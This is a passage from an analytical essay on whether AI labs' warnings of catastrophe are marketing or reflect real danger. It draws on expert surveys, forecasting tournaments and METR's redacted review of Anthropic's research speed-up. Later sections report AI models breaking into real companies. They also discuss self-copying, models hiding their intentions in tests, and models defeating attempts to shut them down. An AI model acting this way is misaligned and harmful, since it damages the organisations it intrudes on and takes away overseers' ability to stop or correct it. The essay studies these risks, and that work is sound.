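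Zarkesh thinks something like this has happened. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh argues that the company has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and giving Chinese developers better models to learn from through distillation, in which one model trains on another's output. Nobody has measured how much of this would have happened without Anthropic, so the six points are as uncertain as the five.

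The reply also gives the company a reason to think badly of its competitors, because the case for outrunning OpenAI is weaker if OpenAI seems more responsible. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

Other objections concern what the company's essays leave out. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 essay, complains that the essay never discusses the incentives of the founders, funders or staff, who would all gain from going faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Both complaints are fair. Amodei's reply could justify a careful company's existence, but it can't show that Anthropic will stay careful when caution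 becomes expensive.

If Anthropic races only because its competitors would be worse, it should be willing to slow down once they agree to limits that outsiders can verify. OpenAI has made a first move by publishing its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well they predict text, with no assurance that competitors would do the same. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch but allows that OpenAI may favour limits based on that measure because they would suit OpenAI. Every possible limit will hurt some companies more than others, and there will be reasonable technical objections to each. Zarkesh worries that Anthropic will raise such objections to any limit that would make it lose its lead, and won't be able to tell whether it is doing so for safety or for its own benefit.

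## Why the evidence does not settle the dispute

If a company can't tell whether it opposes a limit for the sake of safety or for its own benefit, outsiders can hardly rely on its judgement of the danger. They need evidence that would differ depending on whether the danger is real, and so far there is little of it.

### An event that has never happened

An insurer can price a fire policy because thousands of houses burn down every year. No AI system has ever taken over from humanity, so nobody can look up how often it happens. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) mentions one way to estimate the chance of an event without precedent, Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule gives the chance that it happens in the next trial as:

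(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Humanity has survived roughly 100 centuries since it began to farm, so Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of extinction in the next century at 1 ÷ 102, or about 1%. Counting all 3,000 or so centuries of the species' existence gives 0.03%. *ARCHES* calls this use of the rule naive, because if humanity died out in the next hundred years, human activity would almost certainly be the cause. Earlier centuries had no AI, so surviving them is little evidence that humanity would survive it. Someone who counted only the two years or so in which AI agents could plausibly break into a company would get 1 ÷ 4, or 25%, for the next year. The formula doesn't determine which period is relevant. A long record of survival is also less reassuring than it looks, because only a species that has survived can examine its own record.

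A catastrophe would settle the question too late for anyone to use the answer, and the absence of one settles very little. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Suppose a woman is torn equally between a 10% risk and no risk at all. Ten quiet years are certain if there is no risk, but they are also 90% likely if the risk is 10%. At the end of them, her belief in the 10% figure should have fallen from 50% to:

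0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1) ≈ 47%

Researchers can study present systems instead, but those systems may not resemble the ones that people fear. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure how long a task, timed by how long it takes a skilled human, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. On tasks from the evaluator METR, which mostly involve software, that length was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, an experiment that takes a year to design, run and publish would describe models that manage tasks only a tenth as long as the newest ones can. The newest models might be more dangerous, because they can do more before anyone checks their work, or safer, because their developers have fixed the problems the experiment found. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that these capabilities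 are getting harder to measure.

### What AI researchers answered

Without a base rate, people who want a probability have mostly asked experts for one. The estimates range from effectively zero, from Yann LeCun, to 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of opinion across the field, answered by 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

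| Possible cause of extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Newspapers reported the first median, 5%, which means that half of those respondents gave 5% or more. But the first and third rows can't both be right. Any extinction caused by failing to control AI is also caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered each question, so no individual was inconsistent, but the group was. The difference between the means is unlikely to be due to chance, and a smaller survey in 2022 had found a similar one, so mentioning control seems to have made people more worried.

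Other changes of wording mattered more. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked the same about every *occupation*, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. They also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

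Only 15% of the researchers who received the invitation took part. Suppose that half of those who replied would give extinction at least 5%, but only a fifth of the others would. The true share among all the researchers would then be:

0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 20% = 24.5%

Grace and colleagues reduced this danger by describing the survey vaguely in their invitations and offering participants $50. They looked for signs that respondents were unusual and found none that would change the results much. So the 24.5% only illustrates what a low response rate could hide.

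Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully, and nobody had asked them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the questions about extinction never specified how it would happen.

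Dietterich's point about the assumption is fair for some of the survey, but the question behind the 5% figure did not include it. His point about careful analysis is harder to answer. Katja Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most researchers are concerned. That is true, but it is a more modest aim than measuring the risk. The article also reports that groups linked to effective altruism had helped fund her organisation, AI Impacts. Grace said that her colleagues' views varied more than people thought, and that she had written one of the best accounts of the arguments against expecting extinction.

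The survey is still evidence against one version of the marketing charge, that only people selling AI fear extinction. If that were true, few of the other respondents would have given extinction a 5% chance. The researchers also answered anonymously, so they gained no publicity from high estimates. But critics of the warnings can cite the same survey. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about other people's concerns over future risks from AI, 55% said those concerns were due to misunderstandings of AI research, either to a large extent or almost entirely.

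In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) offers a partial explanation: many experts who are highly skilled in machine learning know little about the central ideas of AI safety. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety, and it is hard to tell from a single survey which came first. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience a question adapted from Grace's survey, and the median answer before the talk was about ten times as high as in Grace's survey. They attribute the difference partly to who chose to attend and partly to their own wording.

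*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a more recent figure from the forecasting website Metaculus. In March 2026, Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points. Forecasters on such sites care about their records, which usually encourages accuracy, but this incentive is missing for extinction because no one would be left to lose points for a wrong forecast.

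### Forecasters who argued for eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, tried to improve on surveys by making forecasters defend their answers. Its first attempt, described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, was a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 experts on subjects relevant to human survival and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-term questions. They made forecasts alone and in groups, and the institute rewarded accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

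The median expert gave a 20% chance that, by 2100, a catastrophe from any cause would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave 9%. For extinction through AI, the median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

The forecasting records of experts and superforecasters give little reason to trust one group over the other. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute checked 38 shorter-term forecasts whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. Even if one group had clearly done better, it might not have been any better at forecasting the year 2100.

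In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, reports the results. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism recommended the worried participants, all of whom were experts. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for events that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

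At the start of the project, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their estimates. Misunderstanding can't explain much of the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's case well.

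The groups agreed on more than those numbers show. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a great fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. They differed mostly over how soon AI might far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main influence on the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

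The two groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. There is no base rate for AI, so both comparisons are reasonable, and neither group could show that the other's was wrong.

The participants' best questions were about events that could happen by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views. If no such abilities appeared, the worried group would become somewhat less worried. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2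 percentage points out of 22.7.

An observation can change both sides' estimates and still leave them far apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding these abilities would raise the sceptics' estimate of the risk from 0.12% to 1% and the worried group's from 20% to 28%. Both groups would be more alarmed, but the gap between them would grow from about 20 points to 27. If the worried group had given a 50% chance of finding the abilities, not finding them should lower that group's estimate to 12%, and the gap would shrink to about 12 points.

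The break-ins of 2026 are partial evidence on the shutdown question, because the models got into real systems but nobody tried to shut the models down. Participants also thought it would be highly informative to know whether their own peers would change their minds by a later date. This suggests people partly take their views from others in their circle, which would make the dispute harder to settle with evidence about AI.

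### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Some forecasts of AI progress have already turned out to be much too slow. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents, taken together, forecast that AI would have an even chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27, or by about 2050. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution, found by its AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, as Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

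Specialists who follow the companies closely have made similar mistakes over much shorter periods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. But in November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

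These errors count against anyone who dismisses loss of control because they think capable AI is decades away. They count much less against the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, who already expected very capable AI this century. The institute found that the groups did not strongly disagree about progress in many AI abilities or about AI's near-term economic effects. Even if AI solved every remaining Millennium Prize problem, a sceptic could still think that it would do what people tell it to.

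The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a newer project, may show whether events are changing people's minds. It puts questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves over three years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports the first time the institute repeated a question from the panel's first wave in 2025. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the next wave, in which the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population. Asking the same panel again makes a change of mind easier to see than comparing different surveys. But wording is a problem here too. The institute had to correct its first report after readers noticed that it had misdescribed a question about what other people would conclude.

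### The evidence METR could not publish

Better evidence about the newest models exists, but the companies control who sees it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is the closest look that outsiders have had. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), METR staff worked with the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

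METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests, on which progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. Faster improvement gives people less time to find out what is wrong with a model before its successor arrives, though it is not itself a loss of control.

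Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the details were confidential and could help competitors move faster. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on hidden material. It also reports that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Full publication would therefore help outsiders but might not end the argument.

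What Anthropic told the public also differed from what it told METR. In August the company wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

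Anthropic's figure of 1.97 counts against the simplest form of the marketing charge, since a company that wanted to advertise the power of its AI would have rounded it up. But it doesn't make Anthropic look candid, because the company had a reason to prefer a figure below two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated when the company observes or expects it to go twice as fast as before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works for METR but had not seen the unredacted report, concluded from the public one that Anthropic had already met this threshold. In an amended share prospectus on 10 November, the company said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

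Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business committee, has since tried to see the hidden evidence. He asked for the full report in November, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" but called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same heading, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that the company's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

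Anthropic's redactions are consistent with both views of the company. They could prevent anyone from showing that its warnings are mainly publicity, or they could withhold a method for speeding up AI research that would make a real danger worse. A parliamentary committee does not build AI models, so it could test Anthropic's explanation by asking for a confidential copy. But a refusal would not prove that the warnings are mainly publicity, since the company might reasonably fear a leak.

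### What each view predicts

A warning can be both true and good marketing, so the useful comparison is between a world where the warnings are only marketing and one where the danger is real.

| Observation | If the warnings are only marketing | If the danger is real | Does it separate the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies warn of catastrophe | Likely, because alarm attracts attention | Likely, because staff are alarmed | No |
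| Models misbehave in a company's own tests | Likely, because the company designs the tests | Likely | Hardly, until outsiders repeat them |
| Models break into real companies, and some developers say little about it | Less likely, because companies would want the publicity | Likely | Partly: the misbehaviour is real, but may never become catastrophic |
| A government agency confirms a dangerous ability | Unlikely if companies are bluffing, likely if they advertise accurately | Likely | Only from bluffing about ability |
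| Anthropic speeds up while calling for a slowdown | Likely | Likely, if it fears its competitors | No |
| Anthropic redacts METR's evidence | Likely | Likely | No |
| Ten years pass without a catastrophe | Almost certain | Still likely, unless the risk is high | Slightly |
| A company gives up large sales for a long time to hold back a model | Unlikely | More likely | Yes for sincerity, less for danger |
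| A model in ordinary use defeats a serious attempt to stop it | Very unlikely | More likely | Yes |

The last two rows would be the most informative, but nobody has clearly observed either. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) concerns the fifth row. Critics treat that behavior as proof of hypocrisy, but a company that feared its competitors might do the same.

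The table also limits what each side can claim. A critic who thinks a company gains as much from disclosing a break-in as from hiding it can't count the disclosure as evidence of marketing. Some people who fear AI are no less worried when a model behaves well in a test, because it may be hiding its intentions. If good behaviour doesn't change their estimate of the danger, bad behaviour in the same test shouldn't raise it.

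### Tests that could separate them

Independent replication would provide a check on evidence that companies now keep confidential. As an outside reviewer, METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, and METR criticised the sample size, the framing of the questions and the company's interpretation. But the public has no second opinion on METR's assessment. Another evaluator could study the same material without first seeing METR's conclusions, and publish only its estimate of the research speed-up and its confidence in that estimate. If it estimated a speed-up of 1.2 and METR had estimated 2, readers would learn that the evidence was weak, and the material would stay confidential. Evaluators could also replicate experiments on shutdown,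 on unreleased models, with instructions that the developer had not chosen.

Compulsory incident reports would help because a company that has to report a break-in isn't choosing to publicise it. California already requires reports of serious incidents, and New York will from January. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter of 4 September from the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked the British government what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Reports would need to include how much the models had run. If incidents rise fivefold while use rises tenfold, the models have become safer per run, even though people reading the headlines would think the opposite. A regulator would also have to check that companies were looking for incidents, since Anthropic found its break-ins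 only when it went back through old records.

Both camps could also register predictions in advance. Suppose the worried camp gives a 40% chance, and the sceptics 2%, that by the end of 2028 a model in ordinary use will keep running for a day after its operators try to stop it. If it happens, the odds should move by a factor of 20 towards the worried camp:

0.40 ÷ 0.02 = 20

If it doesn't, they should move by a factor of about 1.6 towards the sceptics:

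0.98 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.6

An independent party would have to decide in advance what counts as trying to stop a model. People who make the marketing charge could register predictions too, for instance that a company will issue fewer warnings once they start driving customers away. At present they can explain a stronger warning as a sales pitch and a milder one as reassurance for investors.

A company's caution is more informative when it is expensive. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so holding back a model that would have added 5% to its revenue would cost it $840 million a quarter. In a written parliamentary exchange, *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), the Conservative MP David Reed asked on 30 November whether the foreign secretary had discussed with the United States Anthropic's decision "to pause the release of its next frontier AI model". The minister Chris Elmore neither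 confirmed nor disputed the pause in his reply. If there is one, its value as evidence will depend on how long it lasts, whether the model was otherwise ready to sell, and whether competitors sell something similar in the meantime. A long and costly pause would be good evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe their warnings, but weaker evidence that the warnings are right.

AI companies' internal messages could show whether executives were bluffing or had planned a warning around a share sale. In the 1990s, American lawsuits forced cigarette companies to release millions of pages of documents, which showed that executives had privately accepted much of the evidence they disputed in public. A court could order an AI company to disclose what its executives wrote to each other before a public warning. Congress could demand the messages without a lawsuit, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal by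 the journalist Kelsey Piper that it subpoena Anthropic. The messages would not reveal what the models can do, but the same order could cover the companies' unpublished test results, including any failed attempts to stop a model.
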